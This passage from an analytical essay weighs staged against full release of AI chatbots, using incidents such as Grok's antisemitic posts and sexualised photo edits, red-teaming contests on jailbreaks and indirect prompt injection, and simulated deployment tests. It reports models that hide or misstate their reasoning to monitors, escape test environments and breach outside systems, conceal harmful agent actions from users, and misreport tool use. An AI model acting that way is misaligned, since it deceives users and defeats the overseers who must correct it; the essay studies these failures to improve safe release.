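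A serious fault can take far longer to appear. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* (2025) describes a flaw in Meta's chatbot that let people read other users' prompts and the answers. The people whose conversations were exposed had no way to notice. Sandeep Hodkasia, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Meta on 26 December 2024, and Meta fixed it four weeks later and paid him $10,000. The press covered it in July 2025. The AI Incident Database added it on 15 August, almost eight months after his report, so a count of the database's incidents that spring would not have included it.

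The count of reported faults also depends on how many people use the system and how many look for faults. In the invented example below, the second release has four times as many users as the first, and people report twice the share of its faults in the first month. The two systems are equally faulty, each eventually producing two showy failures and five slow, private harms per million users.

| | First release | Second release |
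|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 40 million |
| Showy failures | 20 | 80 |
| Showy failures reported in the first month | 8 (40%) | 64 (80%) |
| Slow harms | 50 | 200 |
| Slow harms reported in the first month | 0.5 (1%) | 4 (2%) |
| Total reported in the first month | 8.5 | 68 |
| Reported per million users | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| True total per million users | 7 | 7 |

The count rises eightfold, although neither system is worse. Dividing by the number of users corrects for the larger audience but not for the larger share of faults that people report, so the rate still appears to double. If the second system had half as many faults per user, its count would be 34, still four times the first system's count. Slow harms make up 71% of the true total in both cases but only about 6% of the reports.

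The same caution applies to the lawsuits against OpenAI. Publicity led more families to look at the chats and more lawyers to take the cases, so the growth from one suit in August 2025 to 33 coordinated cases in December 2026 does not show that ChatGPT became more dangerous. Nor do 33 cases among more than 900 million weekly users show that serious harm is extremely rare. Counts can also overstate the harm ChatGPT causes. Among that many people, some will come to harm for unrelated reasons after using it, and some of those cases may end up in court or in a database.

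### What a quiet first week shows

A first week without reported problems is good evidence against a common fault that anyone could see in one exchange, provided many different kinds of people used the system and had some reason to report problems. The rule of three can put an upper limit on the rate of such a fault, but only for interactions in which somebody would have recognised it.

The same week of use reveals almost nothing about harm that takes months to develop. A million people using a chatbot for one week and 20,000 people using it for a year add up to about the same amount of use, but none of the million has reached a second month. If a fault hurts people only after six months of heavy use, a full release and a release to 1% of users will both produce the first cases after six months, so the full release will reveal the fault little sooner. By then, about 100 times as many people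 will have used the chatbot heavily for six months under the full release.

Wide release still has some advantage over following a small group when the harm is rare as well as slow. If one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm within a year, a group of 20,000 has only an 18% chance of including a single case. A developer following a small group would have to look for milder, more common warning signs, such as people talking to the chatbot for much of the night.

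A launch that draws few complaints also does not rule out faults that the developer introduces later. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 and made the first of its three harmful changes on 4 March, so users could not have found that fault in the model's first week.

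## Who is harmed before the repair, and whether they agreed to it

The last premise of the argument for full release is that the harm done before a repair is small or reversible. Google's rate of policy violations is some evidence of how often harm occurs, but who is harmed also matters. Users who know that a product is untested can be careful with it, but other users have no reason to be, and a fault can also hurt people who have never used the product.

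People who joined the waitlist for the new Bing in 2023 knew they were trying something unfinished, as did the adults who accepted BlenderBot 3's warning about offensive replies. The ChatGPT users who got the flattering version of GPT-4o in an A/B test probably did not know this. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms do not ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests, and users lack the protections given to research subjects. The risk is usually minimal because most of these tests compare messages or formats, but a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions poses a greater risk.

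People who never use the product are in the worst position. When Galactica generated fake papers and attributed them to real researchers, those researchers had agreed to nothing, gained nothing from the demo and could not protect themselves by closing the website. Users' ratings also miss harm to people like them, because a user who asks a chatbot for a picture of a classmate in a bikini may rate the result highly.

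### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs its chatbot Grok as an account on X, his social network, so anyone on X can read its replies. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company also changed code that fed instructions to Grok. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the code ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that users could still talk to Grok privately.

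That evening xAI said it could identify problems and update the model quickly "thanks to the millions of users on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The episode supports the claim that people recognise a conspicuous fault quickly. But the users who found this fault were also the audience for the posts, which targeted the Jewish users among them.

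xAI could have found the fault while exposing far fewer readers to it. The fault came from an update to Grok, which was already in wide use, and engineers developed canarying, or trying a change on a small share of traffic first, for this situation. If xAI had sent 1% of Grok's replies through the new code, the same 16 hours would have produced roughly a hundredth of the posts. A few employees could also have read a sample of replies before the change went live.

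The exact cause is less clear. xAI said the change had brought back old instructions, which made Grok draw on users' existing posts even when those were extremist. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Czopek points to Grok's instructions, its training and the material it gathers. All of these may have contributed, but each would need a different repair. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

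### Grok's edited photographs, December 2025 to January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok. Users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, and it posted the results publicly. At first, Musk joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

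The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and, with the help of AI, judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualised. That suggests about 3 million in all, or 190 a minute according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children.

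The two totals are closer than they look, because the CCDH's 3 million includes men and children. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to Newswav. With a sample of 20,000, sampling error could shift the 65% by less than a percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error could shift it by about a fifth in either direction. Classification mistakes could shift both figures more than sampling error could.

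Both estimates count images rather than victims. One person may appear in many images, and some users edited pictures of themselves. The CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Even if only one image in ten showed someone who had not consented, Grok would have made about 300,000 such images.

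X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. It also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation of X. The European Commission opened its own later in January.

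Full restrictions therefore took 16 days, although victims had been complaining since the feature's first days. Charging for the feature reduced the number of users but did not stop a paying user from digitally undressing a stranger, so in the exposure model it lowered *f* without changing *p*.

Testers could also have found this fault without a public release. If 65% of outputs were sexualised, the chance of finding none in ten random outputs is about 3 in 100,000 (0.35¹⁰). By the rule of three, a reviewer who looked at 600 outputs would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one sexualised image of a child. The share was probably lower on the first day, before these requests became popular. But a tester who thought to ask for a bikini would have needed only one request, and users of other image tools had been making such requests for years.

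Grok was doing what its users asked, so few of them had reason to report a fault. Most complaints came from the people in the pictures and from others who saw them. Recognizing the fault therefore depended on people who had no part in the product and could not change it, while the company's owner was treating the feature as a joke.

### What a repair can undo

A developer that withdraws a model from its own servers stops new failures but does not undo the harm from earlier ones. Some of that harm is easy to repair. A person who has read that rocks are nutritious can read a correction, and a company can refund a customer who paid for bad answers.

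Copies are much harder to remove than the original. X can delete a post, but not the picture that a stranger has saved and sent to the victim's school. The same is true of leaked model weights, such as Llama's, and of information. A developer can block the jailbreak that produced a working exploit, but anyone who has the exploit can keep using it. A repair also can't reverse the deaths that families have blamed on months of private conversation with a chatbot.

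Most occurrences of a fault can be trivial while a few do permanent harm, and an average hides those few. If one occurrence in a thousand does lasting harm, a full release in the earlier example of a common fault would cause about 300 lasting harms, and holding the product at 1% would cause about three. The developer can apologise for the other 299,800 occurrences and fix the fault within three days, but the 300 lasting harms remain. In Grok's case, sexualised images of children were about 0.5% of the total and the gravest part of it.

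The premise that the harm is small and reversible holds for AI Overviews' sillier answers, as far as anyone knows, and for most of what Galactica wrote, but the harm from Grok's photographs was neither small nor reversible.

### Society as a laboratory

In the 1990s, Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer described society as a laboratory, because some risks of a new technology appear only in real-world use. Van de Poel (2015) builds on this idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calling a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. By this definition, almost every chatbot is experimental when it is first released.

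Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects until people depend on it and changing it is hard. Better prediction helps only to a limited extent, and it tends to draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios. Van de Poel therefore agrees with developers that some effects appear only in use, but unlike them, he wants society to introduce new technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it. This follows Karl Popper's advice to try reforms on a limited part of society first.

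*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* adds that a genuine experiment requires close monitoring and the ability to stop it. A company that releases a product to everyone and waits for complaints takes the risks of an experiment but meets neither requirement very well.

Medical researchers normally ask for informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same for technology. Van de Poel rejects consent as the main test. A developer often cannot identify everyone a technology may affect, and even if it could, any one of them could veto something that might benefit millions. The information needed for consent may also not exist, because the experiment is meant to reveal risks that nobody knows yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests, but Van de Poel doubts that a majority vote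 in such a group is still informed consent.

Instead, he derives 16 conditions from the principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. To do this, he compares three codes for research on human beings and adapts their rules. Other researchers have since applied the conditions to AI at work in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*. Half of the conditions are enough to distinguish Tay from Grok.

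| Condition | Tay | Grok's image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning first | Partly: Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests but missed the attack | Doubtful: one request would have shown the fault |
| Contain the risk | No: Tay tweeted in public | No: Grok posted the images in public |
| Scale up deliberately | No: anyone on Twitter could take part | No: X narrowed access only after the outcry |
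| Be able and willing to stop | Yes: Microsoft acted within a day | Slowly: full restrictions took 16 days |
| Inform the people affected | Users knew it was a bot; its targets had no warning | People in the photographs had no warning |
| Let them withdraw | Users could stop talking to it | People in the photographs could not |
| Protect vulnerable people | No special protection | Failed: an estimated 23,000 images of children |
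| Reverse or compensate harm | Mostly: staff deleted the worst tweets | Deleting a post leaves the copies |

Tay fails the conditions on containment and scaling, but Microsoft stopped it quickly, and most of the harm was to people's feelings and the company's reputation. Grok's photographs are a clear case because they do badly on every condition. Van de Poel calls his list of conditions a first attempt, and it can't settle close cases because it gives no way to weigh one condition against another.

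The conditions also suggest how to protect people who cannot consent. X cannot ask everyone whose photograph might end up on the site, so it has to contain the harm instead. It could have kept edited images private, limited edits to pictures of the user, or blocked edits that undress people. It adopted a restriction of the last kind in January, so it could have done so in December.

Almost no AI product meets the condition of approval by a democratically legitimate body. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. That comes closer to the condition than a company's own decision, but the government's concern was security, and American officials do not answer to users in other countries. Van de Poel also warns that a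 majority may impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few people, so he adds the right to withdraw and a fair distribution of risks as conditions.

### Objecting to a trial and accepting a launch

Van de Poel's argument favours staged release, but staged release can look worse than full release because the developer openly picks some people to go first. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied that reaction in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In 16 studies, they asked 5,873 participants to rate a decision to give everyone policy A, to give everyone policy B, or to assign people to A or B at random and see which worked better.

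In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions, either on their badges or on a poster. On an appropriateness scale from 1 to 5, they rated the badge 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but rated a trial comparing the two 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted similarly to the public. In a scenario about the design of driverless cars, 11.5% of participants objected to one design, 19.0% to the other, and 28.0% to testing them against each other.

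Across four of the experiments, 18% of participants who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy did so, although nobody had asked for consent there either. About a quarter of those who read about a trial objected to experimenting on people, some using phrases such as "guinea pigs", compared with one of the 791 people who read about a universal policy.

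Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute the finding in *Experimentation Aversion*. They found a problem in the statistics and reported that the effect vanished in the seven scenarios they tested once they corrected it. They argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option. The objections to the driverless car trial could be explained without any special dislike of experiments. If nobody objected to both designs, 30.5% would object to at least one of them, which is more than the 28.0% who objected to the trial.

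In reply, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, reported that people object to trials even when they approve of both options. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, answered a team that had reproduced the original result but did not find the effect in changed scenarios. The effect seems real in the original scenarios, but it is uncertain how far it extends. None of this work tested reactions to a staged release of a chatbot.

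Whoever is right about the psychology, someone who objects to a 1% trial of an untested chatbot because its users have not consented has the same reason to object to a full release, which would expose a hundred times as many people. "We did not want to experiment on our users" is therefore a poor defence of a full release. Meyer and colleagues limit their argument to cases where people find each option unobjectionable and nobody knows which is better. Grok's undressing feature did not meet those conditions, and both a trial and a launch of it would have been wrong.

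A fairer complaint about staging is that it can concentrate the risk on a few users. The common fault in the earlier table occurs 3,100 times in a 1% stage. The same users would have had about 3,000 occurrences in a full release, so going first gives them only about 100 more and spares everybody else. But if the developer keeps the release at 1% until somebody recognises the rare fault, the early users have 103 occurrences among them, compared with about four in a full release, because they spend more than 100 days with the faulty version. A developer can make that fairer by asking for volunteers, paying them, or changing the group every week or two. None of these measures helps people who don't use the product, whom a smaller stage protects only by producing fewer occurrences.

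### When one occurrence is too many

Staging, repair and compensation all depend on the first occurrence of a fault being bearable. In the exposure model, even a developer who notices everything and repairs it instantly needs at least one occurrence to recognize a fault. If a single occurrence could kill a great many people, letting it happen is not an acceptable way to discover the fault.

Releasing in stages still gives the developer some time. If a fault occurs once in a billion interactions on a service with 100 million a day, it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once within 30 days of a full release, and a 3% chance during a 30-day stage at 1%. But the developer learns very little from a month at 1% without the fault. By the rule of three, 30 million clean interactions show only that the rate is probably below one in 10 million, which is compatible with up to ten catastrophes a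 day after full release.

Some people at the leading companies think they may be approaching this case. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and Mills does not say how many employees share the view, but the doubts come from the people who have used the models.

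According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This would undermine both staged releases and laboratory tests. The rule of three assumes that behaviour in a trial is a fair sample of later behaviour. If a model acts differently when it detects monitoring, a million faultless interactions under observation are weak evidence of how it will behave when it isn't monitored.

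One response, which staff at both companies have debated, is to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Like the people in Grok's photographs, Hugging Face was a bystander, but it was harmed without any release. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments.

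OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees use a model outside the research environment and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In the first review, OpenAI checks that the model does what it is supposed to do and that its monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. Once a model passes, staff can let it go online and work inside the company's systems, so a dangerous model that slipped through could reach the outside world before its public release. For the second review, OpenAI runs more safety tests, studies the alerts from internal use and has outsiders test its most capable models. It has held back some models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

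Even the review before internal use may come too late for a catastrophic fault. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Developers who defend public release often cite the same unpredictability, and it is a reason to let people try a model when the worst outcome is a foolish answer. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, though, it is a reason to leave the model switched off until somebody has better evidence.

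## Using a crowd of testers without a full release

Developers can have hundreds or thousands of outsiders test a system without releasing it to everyone. They can hold an open contest, offer a bug bounty, let volunteers opt in to an early version, or give vetted users a preview. They can also replay past users' conversations through the new model, which exposes nobody to it. In a contest, the participants have agreed to take part, and the AI systems they attack can use invented records and pretend payments, so a successful attack harms no bystander.

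A full release supplies large numbers of users, varied users, hostile users and publicity. Each substitute keeps some of these advantages.

| Method | Numbers | Variety | Hostility | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Hundreds or thousands | Mostly people who like attacking AI | High | High if the organisers publish |
| Bug bounty | Often fewer | Mostly specialists | High, for faults that earn money | Low if testers sign secrecy agreements |
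| Opt-in early version | As many as the developer admits | Mostly enthusiasts | Low, unless the developer asks for it | Depends on whether users may talk |
| Vetted preview | Few | Low | High, if the developer asks experts to attack | Low |
| Simulated deployment | Up to millions of past conversations | High, among past users | Only past attacks | None, unless the developer publishes |

### What the contests found

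In August 2023, 2,244 people at the hacker convention DEF CON attacked language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each person had 50 minutes with a randomly selected model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. They held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days and tried 21 kinds of challenge.

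ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to get faulty mathematics from a chatbot, 61% of those to get false geography, and 20% of those to make it excuse human rights violations. Contestants submitted only 2,702 attempts, presumably the ones they thought had worked, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Questions that contained a false claim worked much better than well-known tricks, which mostly failed. One contestant falsely called Qatar the world's biggest iron producer and asked about the effects of this, and the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore.

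Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers with both an invited group and an open crowd. These classifiers are safeguards trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

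The open crowd did better, but that could have been luck. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, averaging one per 3,700 hours, a group that works for 3,000 hours has a 44% chance of finding none (e^(−3,000/3,700)). The prototype was also stricter than the system Anthropic later developed, and it blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. The demo was easier to attack than a real product because an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

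A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan and UK AISI invited people to attack AI agents, which can use tools such as a records database or a shop's checkout. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, several of them unreleased, in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly at every task. Gray Swan (2025) published success rates ranging from 1.5% of chats for the most robust model to 6.5% for the least robust.

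The top five testers in that contest tied at 924 distinct successes each, which is exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios, so they had probably broken nearly every model in every scenario. Any one of them could have supplied most of the findings, but Gray Swan would have had trouble knowing beforehand whom to hire. The contest offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, so an open contest can also help recruit the next group of invited experts.

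Gray Swan has since run a contest on *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over about three weeks, and that 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often in a single turn.

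In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user in its final reply. An ordinary user who met this fault after a launch would see nothing wrong, so *d* in the exposure model would be close to zero. Contestants recognised the fault easily because they had caused it. For faults like this, a few hundred people trying to produce them may learn more in three weeks than millions of users would in a year.

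The 8,648 successes are not all separate faults. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, which could mean that many weaknesses remained or that people were reusing the same few.

Contests are also cheap. Prizes totaled $171,800 in 2025 and $40,000 in the later contest. Excluding staff and computing costs, that is less than $5 per successful attack in both.

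### What the public found later

The DEF CON challenge gave early warning of two faults that later became famous. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary, in which they warned that innocent users might lead a model to give "the answer they want to hear" just by chatting about their preferences. OpenAI took part in the event, and twenty months later it released the flattering version of GPT-4o without having tested for flattery. Google also took part, and nine months after the event its AI Overviews answered a question that assumed people should eat rocks. Neither match is exact, because the contestants were looking for false statements rather than praise, and the rocks answer also had other causes. But both companies had reason to test for the general weakness.

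DEF CON was much less informative about harm that builds up slowly. Its conversations averaged about nine messages, compared with about 82 in Moore and colleagues' logs, and delusions like those in the logs would hardly have had time to develop in a 50-minute slot. The organisers reported that the models did not make aggressive users more extreme and mostly matched the harmfulness of what users wrote, but noted that this matching could reinforce a person's views.

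Anthropic's trials looked for universal jailbreaks, but the one that led to Fable 5's withdrawal was narrow by the company's account, as Willison (2026) noted. Sixteen months earlier, the software developer had written that he was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty sought only a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps (Willison, 2025).

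Attacks that succeeded in the agent contests often worked on other models too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* replayed selected attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. A single attempt made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attempts did so in nearly all of them for most models. Dziemian and colleagues cite several demonstrations of indirect prompt injection in products already in use. But these contests always had an attacker, so they could not have revealed that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without being told to.

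### Bounties and early access

A bug bounty can replace a public launch as a way of finding faults only if it opens before the launch. OpenAI announced its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) four weeks after releasing GPT-5, by which time outsiders had already published jailbreaks. The bounty could still speed up repairs, but the public was already using the model.

The rewards have grown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five biology questions with one universal jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. The company's general bug bounty pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

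If only the first finder gets the full reward, other testers may work for weeks and earn little, which discourages the variety that makes a large group of testers useful. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, at its discretion. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who passed its demo, including two who had not qualified for the advertised prizes.

Vetted previews have fewer and less varied testers, but those testers have more expertise and may have inside information, as UK AISI did on GPT-5.6. A few government experts will find jailbreaks sooner than they learn how a lonely teenager talks to the model.

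For that, a developer needs people who use the product for their own purposes over a long period. An opt-in early version can provide such users, who know they are using something unfinished. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small, because it had expected a fairly subtle update and had not done enough to explain the changes. If early users don't know what has changed, they may not know what to report.

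### Replaying past conversations

In a simulated deployment, the developer takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write another. Software then counts cases of bad behaviour in the new answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests that drew on about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed this use of their data. The method was useful but imprecise, with half of its estimates falling within a factor of 1.5 of the rate that OpenAI measured after release.

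In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted an increase or a decrease in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. The simulation's estimates were less useful for behaviours whose rates barely changed.

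The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to reduce. The method did reveal calculator hacking in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released without knowing about the problem.

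Simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but it classed nearly all the items in some traditional tests as tests. This partly answers the worry that a model may behave well only when it detects monitoring, but a model could still act differently for reasons that it doesn't write down.

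OpenAI estimates that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million interactions a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur about 500 times a day. The simulation also stops after one new answer, so it cannot show how a person would reply. The data exclude ChatGPT's temporary chats and conversations with attached files, where people may behave differently.

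A simulation could probably have revealed GPT-4o's flattery before anyone outside OpenAI used the model, because the fault was common and appeared in single answers. But OpenAI would have had to count flattery as a failure or notice it while looking for new kinds of misbehaviour. Outsiders can run a less accurate simulation using WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for a simulation using OpenAI's own recent data.

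### Objections

Contestants look for whatever wins prizes, and organisers usually choose the targets, but a contest can also reward finding unexpected faults. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers asked participants to find flaws that the model card did not mention, according to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In its 2025 contest, Gray Swan paid for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, which is the fault that Fable 5's repair made worse. Faults that nobody has thought of are hard to grade automatically, so a contest that rewards them needs more human judges and probably has to be smaller.

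Volunteers also differ from the public. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, describes them as testing models against "essentially the whole world of red-teamers", but red-teamers are a narrow group. Organisers can recruit more widely. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and Asian-Pacific languages. Even then, the testers are people who chose to enter a contest. A developer can make up for this by adding a random sample of regular users or a simulation based on their conversations.

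The objection about secrecy is harder to answer, given how often companies have overruled private warnings. Everyone in OpenAI's biology bounty signs a secrecy agreement, and the company has published no results from it. Gray Swan ranked all 22 models from its 2025 contest but withheld the names of seven at the developers' request. The good reasons for keeping a working jailbreak secret don't apply to how many were found, how serious they were, or whether the developer fixed them. Three days after its demo closed, Anthropic reported that participants had beaten the system. After a later contest, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its models and sent the full set to UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. It made public only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on any closed model. A developer could commit to a fixed publication date for such results before a trial, when it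 doesn't yet know whether they will be embarrassing.

A developer that delays its release to run a trial may see a competitor launch first. The delay can be short, since the demo lasted a week and the largest contest a month, and the developer can finish other work in the meantime. A simulation mainly needs computing power. Contests that test several companies' models together also allow comparisons, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that customers could use these comparisons to choose between models. A developer with a good score would then gain something from having waited. If launching first is worth more than that, only a rule that binds all the competitors will keep developers from cutting the trial short.

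### What a good intermediate stage needs

A good trial needs both hostile and ordinary users, and the developer should analyse their results separately. If 100 attackers join 10,000 ordinary users, an overall average will hide almost everything the attackers find. The attackers need instructions and rewards, while the ordinary users need enough time to develop habits with the product.

The developer also needs a measure that gets worse when the fault occurs. Ratings are unsuitable for detecting flattery or an agent that hides what it has done, so reviewers have to read conversations, compare the agent's actions with its account of them, and ask users what they noticed.

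Before the trial starts, the developer should decide which results would stop the launch and give someone outside the launch team the power to enforce that decision. If the developer will accept a serious fault in at most one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 without finding one to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, by the rule of three. The limit for attacks could be set in hours. To be 95% confident that universal jailbreaks take more than 3,700 hours each to find, the developer would need about 11,100 hours of attacks without a success, three times as many as Anthropic's demo attracted. It would also have to assume that later attackers are no more skilled than the testers.

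Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw the new version quickly. That is easiest if the old version is still running and few customers depend on the new one. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should hold the trial on its own servers first.
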